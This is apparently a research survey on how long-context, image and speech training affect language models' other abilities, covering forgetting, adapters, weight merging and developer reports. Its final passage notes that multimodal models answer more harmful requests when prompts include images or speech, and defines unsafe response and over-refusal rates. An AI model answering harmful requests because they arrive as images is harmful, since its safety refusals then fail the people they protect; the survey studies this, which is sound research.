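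Zheng and colleagues propose that long examples train a model to find scattered information. They swapped parts between the ChatQA2 and UltraChat models. Putting ChatQA2's attention weights into the UltraChat model raised its GSM8K accuracy from 54.7% to 67.8%, and the reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's accuracy from 68.8% to 65.2%. Swapping the feed-forward networks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, had a smaller effect on questions about capital cities, with ChatQA2's networks raising the UltraChat model's accuracy from 90.0% to 92.4%, averaged over ten runs. In a search test, the ChatQA2 model's attention heads also focused more often on the words needed for the answer.

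These experiments found the advantage in both parts of the network, but they compared ChatQA2 only with UltraChat, the weaker short dataset. Swapping parts between the ChatQA2 and Tulu-v2 models would show whether the advantage comes from long examples or from something missing in UltraChat.

Fine-tuning on long data also made the model more likely to rely on its input, even when the input was false. The researchers put a false statement in the prompt, for instance that Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA, and asked whether the city is in China. The UltraChat model answered 99.8% of such questions correctly and the ChatQA2 model 50%, no better than guessing. On similar questions about technology, celebrities and sport, the ChatQA2 model scored 21 to 29 points lower. This reliance is a drawback, and possibly a safety problem, when the input is false, but an assistant that answers questions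 about a contract should rely on the contract over its memory. Mixing the two datasets gave intermediate behaviour. An even mixture did best on GSM8K, while long data alone did best on MMLU.

### Testing the explanations

The choice of benchmarks does not explain the disagreement. *LongReD* includes all nine tests that Zheng and colleagues used. On those nine, Llama-3-8B's average fell from 55.2 to 50.5 after its context was extended to 32,000 tokens using only long text, about as much as it fell on the full set. The prompts differ somewhat, but not enough to turn a drop of that size into a gain.

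The training stage matters more, mainly because it determines the baseline. Zheng and colleagues started from ProLong after its context window had been extended, so all five of their models began with any damage the extension had caused. Their fine-tuning also did not change the position encoding, which removes one source of drift. Neither point shows that supervised fine-tuning is inherently safer than continued pretraining, because no experiment in either study compares the two stages using the same texts and position encoding.

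A changed encoding does not always cause a large loss, either. In *LiteLong*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on samples of 128,000 tokens, which its original encoding could not handle. They built each sample from documents on one topic, drawn from educational web pages and a curated knowledge corpus. The model averaged 62.05 on short tasks before this training and 61.92 after it. When Dong and colleagues trained the same model with the same window on long text alone, it lost five points.

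Better data is a plausible reason, but Jia and colleagues also trained on about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as Dong and colleagues. The extra training could have repaired more of the drift. In discussing the limits of their work, Dong and colleagues cite earlier projects in which some short-text abilities held steady or improved after more than 100 billion tokens. *LiteLong*'s average could also have stayed stable because gains in some skills offset a loss in another, such as coding.

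*LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that data matter. Chen, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned two base models that already accepted long inputs on nine long-document datasets, using 2,048 examples from each and three runs per dataset. Across the datasets, average scores on nine short-input tests ranged from 56.1 to 64.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 60.2 to 68.8 for Qwen3.5-4B. Both ranges span more than eight points, which exceeds any gap between long and short data found by Zheng and colleagues, so the choice of long dataset can matter more than the choice between long and short data.

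Chen and colleagues conclude that their data harm short-context ability no more than the alternatives do. They did not test the models before fine-tuning, so their comparison cannot show whether long-context fine-tuning did any harm. The Llama versions scored between 34% and 60% on MMLU, which seems low compared with the 64.8% that Dong and colleagues measured for the older Llama-3-8B, though the prompts may have differed. Some results also varied greatly when the training was repeated. For one dataset, the standard deviation of Llama's MMLU score across the three runs was 9 points, so studies that report one score per dataset, as Zheng and colleagues do, may be unreliable.

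Long-context training can do little harm to performance on short tasks, perhaps partly because much of it uses short contexts. In *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier text from the same document each token could draw on. In a stream cut into sequences of 16,000 tokens, 72.6% of the training loss fell on tokens with less than 4,000 tokens of usable context. Developers join short documents to fill a sequence, and tokens near the start of a long document also have little text before them. Such a stream therefore includes a good deal of unplanned replay of short-context training.

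Their method, EXACT, gives more weight to tokens with long contexts. Across six short benchmarks and three models, it averaged 52.11%, compared with 51.85% for ordinary long-context training. A gain of 1.7 points on MMLU accounts for the whole difference. Zhu and colleagues describe short-task ability as preserved, but they compare only models that had gone through long-context training, and again leave out the original models. The reweighting was also mild, raising the share of the loss on tokens with long contexts from 27.4% to 30.3%.

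### Does short training preserve long-context ability?

ProLong is the best-known case suggesting that short fine-tuning is sufficient for a model with enough earlier long-context training. According to Zheng and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned the extended model on UltraChat alone, whose conversations average fewer than 600 tokens, and found that adding synthetic long instructions did not further improve performance on long tasks. However, this compares only two fine-tuning mixtures, and a model could lose some ability under both.

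Newer results are compatible with this. Zhu and colleagues finished training all their models with supervised fine-tuning on Dolly-15K, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the Llama 3.1 8B model with standard long-context training scored 87.1% on RULER at lengths up to 16,000 tokens and 78.3% at 24,000 to 64,000. Fine-tuning on short data did not erase the model's long-context ability, but without RULER scores from before that stage, we can't rule out a loss of several points.

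*LongForge* offers weak evidence of the opposite. Of the seven existing datasets it tested, LongFaith has the shortest documents, and models trained on it had the lowest RULER scores, 75.9 for Llama and 85.3 for Qwen, compared with 86.4 and 92.4 for the best existing datasets. LongFaith's answers are also unusual in containing long written chains of reasoning, so document length may not be responsible for the low scores.

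During continued pretraining, replacing some long text with short text did little harm to long-context performance. In *LongReD*, the run that mixed lengths scored 85.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, compared with 82.8 for long text alone, and the two were level at 128,000. Distilling from the original model on short texts was riskier. When Dong and colleagues lengthened those texts from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the full original context window, the RULER score fell from 85.0 to 75.5. They found a sharp break in the model's internal representation of position at the edge of the old window, which suggests that distillation had tied the new model too closely to its former limit.

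The amount of short training probably matters too. NVIDIA's vision model, whose RULER score collapsed, had been trained without very long inputs. That training used over a hundred times as many tokens as Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning, but it also included images. None of these studies tested whether preference training on short examples weakens long-context ability.

A measure from Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, might help to detect such a loss. It asks a model to predict the next token twice, from two different lengths of the same preceding text, and compares the two sets of probabilities, y and y′:

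−(⟨y′, log y⟩ + ⟨y, log y′⟩)

A model that handles length well should give similar predictions, and so have a low value on this measure. Across seven models, the measure had a correlation of −0.85 with scores on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, compared with −0.55 for ordinary training loss. Seven models is a small sample, and two with the same value of 2.8 scored 9.2 and 24.2 on the benchmark. Du and colleagues also compared different models rather than one model before and after short fine-tuning, so the measure cannot yet replace a direct test on long inputs.

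## A model that both reads and draws images, fine-tuned once and then in sequence

Most of the models discussed so far answer only in text. When a model also produces images, training on one kind of output can damage the other. Colasurdo and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B. A single fine-tuning run did no measurable harm outside its target. In sequences of three runs, the second run destroyed what the first had taught and, in at least one sequence, left the model unable to write English.

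*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes a model with a shared backbone but separate encoders and output layers. One encoder prepares pictures for questions about them. For drawing, a second encoder represents a picture as a 24 by 24 grid of tokens from a fixed set of 16,384, and the backbone learns to predict these one at a time, as it does words. One output layer, or head, turns the backbone's vectors into probabilities for image tokens, and another does the same for about 100,000 text tokens. DeepSeek's developers mixed text and image generation in every training step, so the backbone always had to work with both heads.

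Colasurdo and colleagues trained the model on one output at a time. They attached small LoRA matrices to the shared backbone and kept both heads fixed, so any damage had to arise in the backbone.

### Choosing targets the model handled poorly

Training a model on material it already handles well barely changes its weights, so finding no damage afterwards means little. The researchers therefore chose targets that Janus-Pro handled poorly, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

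perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 40 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 40 equally likely tokens.

The researchers divided the model's perplexity on each candidate text by its perplexity on ordinary English. The ratio was 4.0 for poetry, 2.3 for Welsh and 1.2 for medical abstracts. They rejected a substitution cipher, with a ratio of 10.3, because the model could master it by learning which letter replaces which. For images, they chose black-and-white line sketches and an anime style with 1,141 captioned pictures.

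The ratio did not predict how much the model would change. Poetry was the most unfamiliar text but changed the weights least, by 1.3% of their overall size, compared with 1.9% for Welsh.

### One run at a time

After the Welsh run, perplexity on unseen Welsh text fell from 40.7 to 9.6. The model had learned to imitate Welsh Wikipedia rather than to write the language well, and its Welsh was still repetitive. Other abilities held steady:

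| Test | Before | After Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| General English (perplexity) | 13.71 | 12.16 |
| MMLU (%) | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| POPE (%) | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| MME (points) | 1,785 | 1,800 |

Image generation barely changed either. On a measure of the distance between two sets of images, the Welsh-trained model's pictures were about a tenth as far from the original model's as the anime-trained model's pictures were.

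Training on anime had equally little effect on text and visual questions, whatever the size of the LoRA matrices. Training on line sketches had the largest side effects. It lowered the MME score from 1,785 to 1,713, a drop of about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. Two of the strongest poetry runs also slightly lowered scores on visual questions. If single runs do cause a loss, it may appear there first, but these changes are too small to show that they do.

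Most runs anchored the output being trained to the original model's output. Removing the anchor made no clear difference to the untrained abilities, so the anchor did not protect them. Other kinds of training may be more harmful. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that Janus-Pro-1B scored lower than the original on most image-understanding tests after being trained on its own outputs with either of two methods.

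### Three runs in a row

Next, the researchers trained the same LoRA matrices on three targets in turn, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. Chain A went from Welsh to anime to medicine, and chain B went in the reverse order. The first three numeric columns are perplexities. The POPE scores come from a smaller sample of questions than before.

| After | Welsh | Medicine | General English | POPE (%) |
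|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 | 87.5 |
| A1: Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 | 87.0 |
| A2: anime | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 | 87.3 |
| A3: medicine | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 | 87.3 |
| B1: medicine | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.87 | 86.8 |
| B2: anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 81.9 |
| B3: Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.37 | 87.3 |

Anime training had not affected the model's text ability when it started from the original model, but it ruined that ability when it followed a text run. In both chains the model became far worse at its first target than a model that had never trained on it. A model that gave every token the same probability would score roughly 100,000. The Welsh figure in chain B is higher than that, so the model was confidently wrong. The model from step A2 produced only blank space when the researchers asked it to continue an English sentence, but it drew anime pictures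 normally.

The collapse in chain A barely affected the standard benchmark scores. MMLU went from 47.7% to 47.2%, and POPE did not fall. This is probably because the researchers scored these tests by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model did not have to write anything. In chain B, where the damage was greater, POPE fell by about 5 points, MMLU by 4 and MME by 155.

The third run, on text again, repaired general English but not performance on the first target. Chain A ended with a Welsh perplexity of 40.80, almost the same as that of a model trained only on medicine (40.77), so no measurable benefit of the Welsh run remained. Chain B ended with a medicine perplexity of 10.91, still better than the original 12.8. Some of that improvement may come from training on text in general, since the Welsh run in chain A also lowered medicine perplexity, to 12.07.

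Colasurdo and colleagues attribute the damage to the training objective, which corrects only the output being trained. That can't be the whole explanation, because the single anime run also left text uncorrected and did no harm. Most of the anime style also survived the third run in each chain, even though that run left images uncorrected.

Reusing the LoRA matrices may partly explain the result. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a multiple of BA, the product of two small matrices, and B starts at zero. After a text run, both matrices hold what the model has learned about text, and the image run overwrites them. Alternatively, the weights may have moved too far from their original values. Merging the first adapter into the backbone and starting a fresh one would help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

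### Slower training and an anchor for text

Two further experiments varied the anime step of chain A. In the first, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth to test whether restarting at the full rate had caused the collapse. Welsh perplexity still rose from 9.56 to 669, about 16 times that of the original model. This is a seventh of the perplexity after the full-rate run, but perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and the loss still rose about two-thirds as much as it had at the full rate. The model also failed to learn the anime style. Its images were 0.26 from real anime pictures on the researchers' measure, compared with about 0.24 for the original model and 0.13 for the full-rate run.

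The second experiment added an anchor for the text output. The loss during image training became

L = L_img + λ_img · KL_img + λ_txt · KL_txt

L_img is the ordinary loss on image tokens. Each KL term measures how far the model's predictions for one type of output, image or text, have moved from those of the original model. The earlier image runs used λ_img = 0.5 and λ_txt = 0. The new run used λ_txt = 1, with the text KL term computed on English Wikipedia passages.

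Perplexity on general English ended at 13.53 with the anchor, compared with 229.8 without it and 13.71 for the original model. The model learned the anime style as well as before. The text term was about 300 times smaller than the image loss, but it was enough because nothing else in the loss constrained the text output. The researchers measured English on other passages from the same source, so the result does not show whether the anchor also protects dialogue or code.

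Perplexity on Welsh ended at 168.8, far better than 4,634 but still about four times the original model's 40.7. The anchor text contained no Welsh, so it did not fully protect even the little Welsh that the original model knew. Adding Welsh passages would not have preserved what the model had since learned, because the penalty is smallest when the model predicts exactly as the original did. A strong anchor would therefore pull perplexity back towards 40.7 and away from the 9.56 it had reached.

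Preserving the model's newly learned Welsh would require a reference model that had also learned it. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) describes a method that records the current network's responses before each new task and trains the network to keep producing them. The reference here would be the model after its Welsh run, preferably with Welsh text as input. Colasurdo and colleagues discussed this approach but did not test it.

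Researchers have applied similar anchors to other outputs. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a penalty that limits changes to a speech model's sound predictions while its text answers improve. In *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (2026), the anchor preserves a model's ability to produce ordinary language while it learns to output item codes. This anchor uses text that the model generates during training, so the penalty applies to the kind of sentences the model currently produces.

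### Welsh in text but not in pictures

Learning Welsh from text barely improved the model's ability to draw from Welsh prompts, even though its text and image outputs share a backbone. The researchers wrote 30 prompts in both languages and scored how well each image matched the English version of its prompt. The original model scored 26.3 with English prompts and 10.7 with Welsh ones. Welsh training raised the Welsh score by 0.48, with a standard error of 0.24, which closed 3% of the gap. Different Welsh prompts produced different images, but all of them resembled the generic landscape that the model drew from an empty prompt.

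Accuracy on 28 yes-or-no questions in Welsh about pictures also stayed at chance. This is weak evidence about vision, because the original model did no better when an English sentence replaced the picture. The training text was encyclopedia articles with no instructions or images, so training on Welsh captions paired with pictures might give a different result.

### How far the result reaches

All of this evidence comes from one model, and most runs used a single random seed. The researchers repeated the anime step of each chain with a different seed, and both collapses recurred, with general English at 270 in chain A and 1,679 in chain B. Each chain had only three runs, with images always in the middle, so the results cannot show whether damage grows over longer sequences or whether a second text run on a different subject would also have caused a collapse. The flat scores after single runs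 are also hard to interpret because the smallest loss these benchmarks can detect is unknown.

A second study of the same model found much less damage. In *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-7B on seven image-understanding tasks, then taught it to draw 19 particular subjects from a few pictures of each. Its understanding scores barely changed. The image training used a tenth of the learning rate used in the anime runs and included unrelated examples to keep training stable. Either difference might explain why the damage was smaller. The study did not measure perplexity on general text.

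Other models may get worse after a single fine-tuning run. In *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*, Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025) fine-tuned Chameleon on image generation alone. Chameleon handles text and image tokens in one stream. Its accuracy fell from 51.5% to 45.8% on ScienceQA and from 23.5% to 12.3% on TextVQA. On ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a photograph, it fell from 16.5% to zero. The scoring required exact answers, so the zero may partly reflect a change in how the model answered.

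### Separate adapters for text and images

Wei and colleagues' remedy, Modality-Decoupled Experts (MoDE), gives each modality its own LoRA matrices. Text tokens pass through four small adapters, and a router sets how much each one contributes. Image tokens pass through a separate adapter, and an anchor keeps its image predictions close to the original model's.

The researchers trained Chameleon on five image-understanding tasks in sequence and then tested how well it could draw. In the table, prompt match measures how well pictures fit their descriptions. FID is a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over the five tasks at the end of the sequence.

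| Training | Prompt match | FID | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.259 | 52.1 | 22.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.216 | 56.1 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA with an image anchor | 0.248 | 52.8 | 30.8 |
| MoDE's text adapters only | 0.258 | 51.3 | 33.0 |
| Full MoDE | 0.246 | 53.7 | 33.5 |

The anchor alone recovered most of the lost image quality, as in the Janus-Pro experiment, though this result comes from a single run. The simplest version of MoDE, with no image adapter, preserved drawing best and lost only half a point of accuracy. It may be the better choice for a developer who wants to improve answers about images without harming drawing.

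Wei and colleagues argue that separate adapters remove the gradient conflict between text and images, because a training step on one modality doesn't change the other's weights. But the separation is incomplete, since the question-answering loss also trains the image adapter and the words of a drawing prompt pass through the text adapters. This may be why full MoDE still lost some image quality.

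Separating modalities also does not prevent forgetting within one of them. With MoDE, Chameleon scored 80.7% on ImageNet just after training on it, but ended at 14.7%, below its original score. On Janus-Pro-1B, MoDE reduced the average drop in score on earlier understanding tasks from 27.4 to 14.5 points.

*Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes separating less of the model. In Janus-Pro, the gradients for understanding and drawing had an average cosine of −0.13. Their inner product also predicted how a drawing step would change the understanding loss, with a correlation of 0.84. This directly supports the first-order formula in a multimodal model, at least for single steps. But when individual tokens were compared, about a third of the pairs had gradients that agreed. The method therefore splits the feed-forward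 networks and keeps attention shared, so that the two tasks can still help each other.

Wang and colleagues compared four models that share different amounts of their weights between understanding and drawing images. Learning to draw new subjects lowered understanding scores by 3.6 points in Chameleon and 2.4 in OmniDiffusion, both of which share their whole backbone. Scores fell by almost nothing in Janus-Pro. They did not fall at all in BAGEL, which has separate weights for drawing, so training that changes only those weights cannot affect understanding. These results are consistent with the idea that sharing causes the damage, but the models also differ in their original training and in the learning rates used.

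Even BAGEL forgot earlier subjects as it learned new ones. Its score for how well pictures of the first subject matched their descriptions fell from 0.81 to 0.09 after it learned all 19. The other three models' scores fell by similar proportions, between 84% and 90%.

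## Models whose makers report little or no loss

The developers of several recent models report adding images or speech to a language model with little or no loss of text ability. If they are right, the losses described so far came from particular training recipes, and other recipes can avoid them. Some developers freeze the original weights, some average them with the newly trained ones, and some train on all modalities together from an early stage.

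The strength of such a report depends on its baseline. Suppose a text model scores 80 on some test. It would score 84 after another trillion tokens of text, but it scores 81 after a trillion tokens of mixed text and images. Its developers can truthfully report a one-point gain over the earlier checkpoint, although the model scores three points lower than it would have with text alone. Comparison with an earlier checkpoint shows whether an update made the model worse for its users. To measure the loss caused by a new modality, developers have to train a single-modality model on matched data with matched compute, which is expensive and rarely done.

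### Freezing the backbone

Meta protected text ability in Llama 3.2 Vision, released in 2024, by keeping the language model's weights fixed. It added cross-attention layers to the language model instead of placing image tokens in the text sequence. In these layers, the text tokens supply the queries, and the image supplies the keys and values. When a request has no image, the model skips the added layers and computes exactly what the original text model would.

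According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), this design scores lower on vision-language tests than full fine-tuning does. Microsoft's developers tried to avoid that cost in Phi-4-multimodal. They froze Phi-4-Mini, a text model with 3.8 billion weights, and trained one set of LoRA matrices for vision and another for speech. In simplified form, a weight matrix W then turns a vector x into

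W x + s_v · B_v A_v x + s_a · B_a A_a x

where the B and A matrices are the trained additions for vision (v) and audio (a). Each switch s is 1 when its adapter is in use and 0 when it is not. For plain text both switches are 0, which leaves only W x.

The vision adapter has 370 million weights and the speech adapter 460 million, each roughly a tenth of the backbone. Together with the encoders and connectors, they add 1.73 billion weights, so this protection increases the model's size by nearly half.

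Zhu, Gong and colleagues found that a model learns much less when everything except the connector is frozen. Adapters inside the backbone can learn more, and Microsoft's developers report that theirs beat cross-attention designs and perform about as well as fully fine-tuned models. But models from different developers also differ in their data and backbones, so a cleaner test would train two copies of Phi-4-Mini on the same multimodal data, one with adapters and one with full fine-tuning.

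The guarantee covers only requests without images or sound. Once a user attaches a picture, the vision adapter also changes how the model processes the words around it. The adapter itself can also lose abilities it learned earlier in training. Microsoft's developers trained it on single images, then on several images and video frames, and then on pictures with spoken questions. In the last step, they replayed earlier text and image data to preserve performance. Freezing also prevents training on images from improving text performance, an effect that some developers of jointly trained models report.

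### Averaging the old weights with the new

Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Aya Vision*, let the backbone change and then moved it part of the way back. Their models, from Cohere Labs, answer questions about images in 23 languages. They fine-tuned the backbone and connector on about 10 million examples and then averaged each backbone weight with its original value:

W_merged = α · W_multimodal + (1 − α) · W_text

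The text model has no vision encoder or connector, so the merged model's come from the multimodal model. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* gives α as 0.4 for the 8-billion-weight model, so a weight of 1.00 in the text model and 1.10 in the multimodal model would become 1.04.

A simple calculation shows why such a compromise can work. Suppose the text loss grows with the square of the distance from the text model's weights, and the vision loss with the square of the distance from the multimodal model's. At α = 0.4, the merged model is 40% of the way from the text model to the multimodal model. It keeps 0.4², or 16%, of the damage to text and gives up 0.6², or 36%, of the improvement in vision. Real losses may not follow this pattern, and the loss can rise sharply between two models whose weights are far apart.

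Dash and colleagues report that merging raised text win rates by up to 50.2% and vision win rates by up to 20.5% compared with the unmerged model. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, here another AI model, prefers one model's answer to a rival's. If these are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a 50.2% gain would raise a win rate from 30% to about 45%. The vision gain is surprising because a simple trade-off between text and vision would predict a loss. One possible reason is that the vision benchmark rewards relevance, fluency and engagement as well as image understanding, so the merged model may have won more often by writing better answers, even if its image understanding did not improve.

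Even after merging, the 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision model trailed the language model it started from by 5.9 points on m-ArenaHard, a set of open-ended text requests in 23 languages. The points apparently count wins minus losses. Compared with their own starting language models, Pangea-7B trailed by 16.4 points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 22.1 and Molmo-7B by 44.1, although Pangea's and Molmo's developers had included about 10% plain text in their fine-tuning data. The four models also differ in training data, so merging may not be the only reason Aya Vision lost least. The evaluation suite covers text and still images, but not video, speech or long documents.

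Choi and colleagues had much less success merging on Qwen2.5-VL. The starting point may explain the difference. Aya Vision's backbone began as the same final, preference-trained text model that its developers later merged back in. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) also gives this as the reason the setup suits merging. Choi and colleagues may not have had the exact text model that Qwen2.5-VL was trained from. They also used a stricter measure, IFEval, which can penalize a stray comma that a judge might overlook.

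Where merging works, it needs neither extra training, such as the repair stages NVIDIA added to Nemotron, nor a reference model during training, such as the anchor Colasurdo and colleagues used. The best α may depend on the model's size. When Cohere Labs described its smaller model, with 3.35 billion weights, it had not yet tried merging at that scale and planned to test values of α from 0.3 to 0.7.

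### Qwen3-Omni before and after post-training

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-controlled evidence that training on all modalities together need not harm text performance. Qwen's developers compared three base models (models that had not yet gone through post-training), each with 30 billion weights. One trained on text alone, one served as the vision baseline, and the third, Qwen3-Omni, trained on the same text and visual data plus audio. The developers matched the learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and number of passes over each modality's data.

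The Omni model scored higher than the text model on seven of 13 text tests, lower on five and the same on one. Its average was 0.7 points higher, and its largest drop was one point, on a coding test. It scored higher than the vision model on nine of 12 tests, with an average gain of 0.5 points. The result most in need of replication is the drop in accuracy from 71.9% to 69.5% on MVBench, a test on short videos. Assuming the usual 4,000 questions, that drop is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, though one such gap among 25 tests could still be due to chance.

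The experiment compares a multimodal model with single-modality models, with data matched within each modality. The developers also describe the compute as exactly matched, which must mean per modality, because a model that processes the same text plus images and audio needs more compute in total. The experiment shows that adding other modalities need not damage text performance when the amount of text stays the same. It does not cover the case that Keh and colleagues studied, in which images replace some of the text. None of the 13 text tests uses long documents, and the study had no audio-only model.

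The finished models look worse than Qwen's text-only models of the same size. This table compares them in standard versions and in "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering.

| Test | Text-only, standard | Omni, standard | Text-only, thinking | Omni, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 89.3 | 86.6 | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 70.4 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
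| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 61.3 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 73.7 |
| MultiPL-E (coding) | 83.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 84.7 | 81.0 | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| BFCL-v3 (tool use) | 65.1 | 64.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 |
| PolyMath (multilingual mathematics) | 43.1 | 37.9 | 52.6 | 47.1 |

Over the full set of tests, the standard Omni model scored lower than its text-only counterpart on 10 of 11, and the thinking version scored lower than its own on 11 of 12. The average deficit was about 3.5 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the standard version scored 76.0%, against 90.0% for the text-only model. Deficits this consistent are unlikely to be chance, although Qwen's developers describe the models as on par with their text-only counterparts.

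The cause is less clear because the developers matched only the pretraining, so the text-only models may have had better post-training for text. Whatever the cause, the claim of no degradation has good support for the base models but little for the versions people use.

The gap is smaller in the successor, according to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. The larger of its two models averaged 1.2 points below its text-only counterpart on 12 text tests, scoring lower on ten of them. The largest fall was from 62.0% to 57.0% on AA-LCR, a long-document test with only about 100 questions, so the fall amounts to about five answers. On LongBench v2, another long-document test, the difference was 0.6 points. Instruction following did not decline, with a tie on IFEval and a gain of 1.5 points on IFBench. The developers credit distillation and reinforcement learning for this. As with the earlier models,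 the comparison does not control for differences in data or compute.

### Qwen3-VL and the extra training behind a gain

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* claims that the largest Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, beats its text-only counterpart on most language tests. Qwen's developers included text-only data in the training mixture whenever they trained the backbone, and raised its share when they lengthened the inputs to 32,768 tokens.

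The developers also changed how much each example counts. Suppose the losses on an example's n tokens add up to S. Averaging within each example gives S/n, so a long text answer counts no more than a short answer about a picture. Using S makes an answer of 10,000 tokens count about 100 times as much as one of 100 tokens. The developers chose a square-root compromise, presumably S/√n, under which the long answer counts about 10 times as much. They report that it improved multimodal performance without harming text performance.

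The comparison with the text-only model doesn't isolate the effect of training on images. Qwen3-VL started from Qwen3's weights, trained on more than two trillion further tokens, some of them plain text, and was then distilled from stronger models. Any of this further training could have raised its text scores and hidden a loss caused by training on images. A model can also score higher on most tests while getting worse at a particular skill. Choi and colleagues found that one Qwen3-VL model beat its text-only counterpart on knowledge but not at following exact instructions.

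### When the images arrive

Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), tested whether introducing images earlier helps. It trained three versions on the same total amounts of text and visual data, with visual data making up 10% of all tokens. It either spread the visual data evenly over the whole run or concentrated it towards the end.

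| Visual data begin | Visual share from then on | Text knowledge | Code | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 45.5 | 24.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 |
| Halfway | 20% | 43.9 | 24.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 43.1 | 24.0 | 39.0 | 61.5 |

Starting early was better in all four columns. The early and halfway versions scored almost the same on text reasoning, which the table omits. In the two later starts, text ability dropped when images were introduced and then gradually recovered. The run by Choi and colleagues showed a similar pattern, and its instruction following was worst near the beginning. Some of the losses other researchers report may therefore have been measured during such a temporary drop.

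The experiment has no text-only version, so it supports adding images early rather than late but can't show that adding them leaves text ability unharmed. Kimi K2.5's own joint training began from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a text model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and continued for about another 15 trillion tokens of text and visual data. Its images therefore arrived roughly halfway through training, as in the table's middle row, rather than early.

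The finished model still beat Kimi K2 Thinking, its text-only predecessor, on all seven text tests that the developers used to compare the two. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, it scored 87.6% against 84.5%. As with Qwen3-VL, the newer model had far more training, including extra code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding vision on text performance.

### Gains that cross between modalities

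Visual reinforcement learning raised Kimi K2.5's scores on text tests, which Moonshot's developers ran before and after the training. They rewarded correct answers on tasks that require an image, such as counting objects, reading charts and solving illustrated science problems.

| Text test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |

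Only the MMLU-Pro gain is clearly larger than chance variation. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference is around 0.45 points. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and LongBench v2 has 503, so their standard errors are more than 3 points if the scores are treated as independent.

The baseline is the checkpoint from just before the visual stage. Moonshot's developers suggest that practice with visual tasks made the model better calibrated on text questions that involve similar skills, such as counting. But reinforcement learning on text problems might have raised the scores as much or more, and only a matched text run could test this. The three tests also leave out coding and exact instruction following, which fared worst in several of the models trained to handle images.

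Transfer in the other direction, from text to images, seems to be stronger. Moonshot's developers used only text in supervised fine-tuning and had the model process images by writing Python code. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples at this stage gave much worse results on visual tasks that require tools, possibly because good examples were scarce. After the text-only stage, the model sometimes ignored images, which the developers meant to correct with visual reinforcement learning.

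*Mage-VL* (July 2026) describes another team's test of the same idea. The team replaced visual fine-tuning with an equal number of tokens of text-only mathematics and code, then applied the same kind of multimodal reinforcement learning. Their version did better than the standard recipe on 19 of 24 image tests. But the subject matter changed along with the modality, so some of the gain may come from practice in mathematics. The image tests also don't measure whether text ability changed.

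The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* only partly agrees with Moonshot's result from reinforcement learning. It reports that text substantially improves vision and audio, but that adding images or sound produced no measurable gain in language. These findings are from pretraining, so they don't contradict Moonshot's.

*See the Text* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters improved more on five plain-text tests when fine-tuned on instructions rendered as images than when fine-tuned on ordinary text. Because the images showed writing, the result may not extend to photographs or video.

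## Whether safety training in text carries over to other inputs

Many multimodal models start from a language model already trained, on text alone, to refuse harmful requests. These refusals carry over only partly to images and speech, even though the same backbone processes them. Models tend to answer more harmful requests after being trained on images, and they tend to answer more when a request includes an image or is spoken than when it is only text. Text-only safety training seems to carry over better when it comes after the image training.

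The unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing or redirecting. A model that refuses everything would score zero, so studies also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The rate also depends on the judging method. Some studies count any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, even gibberish. Others use a classifier, which can miss harmful answers.

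### Weaker refusals in plain text

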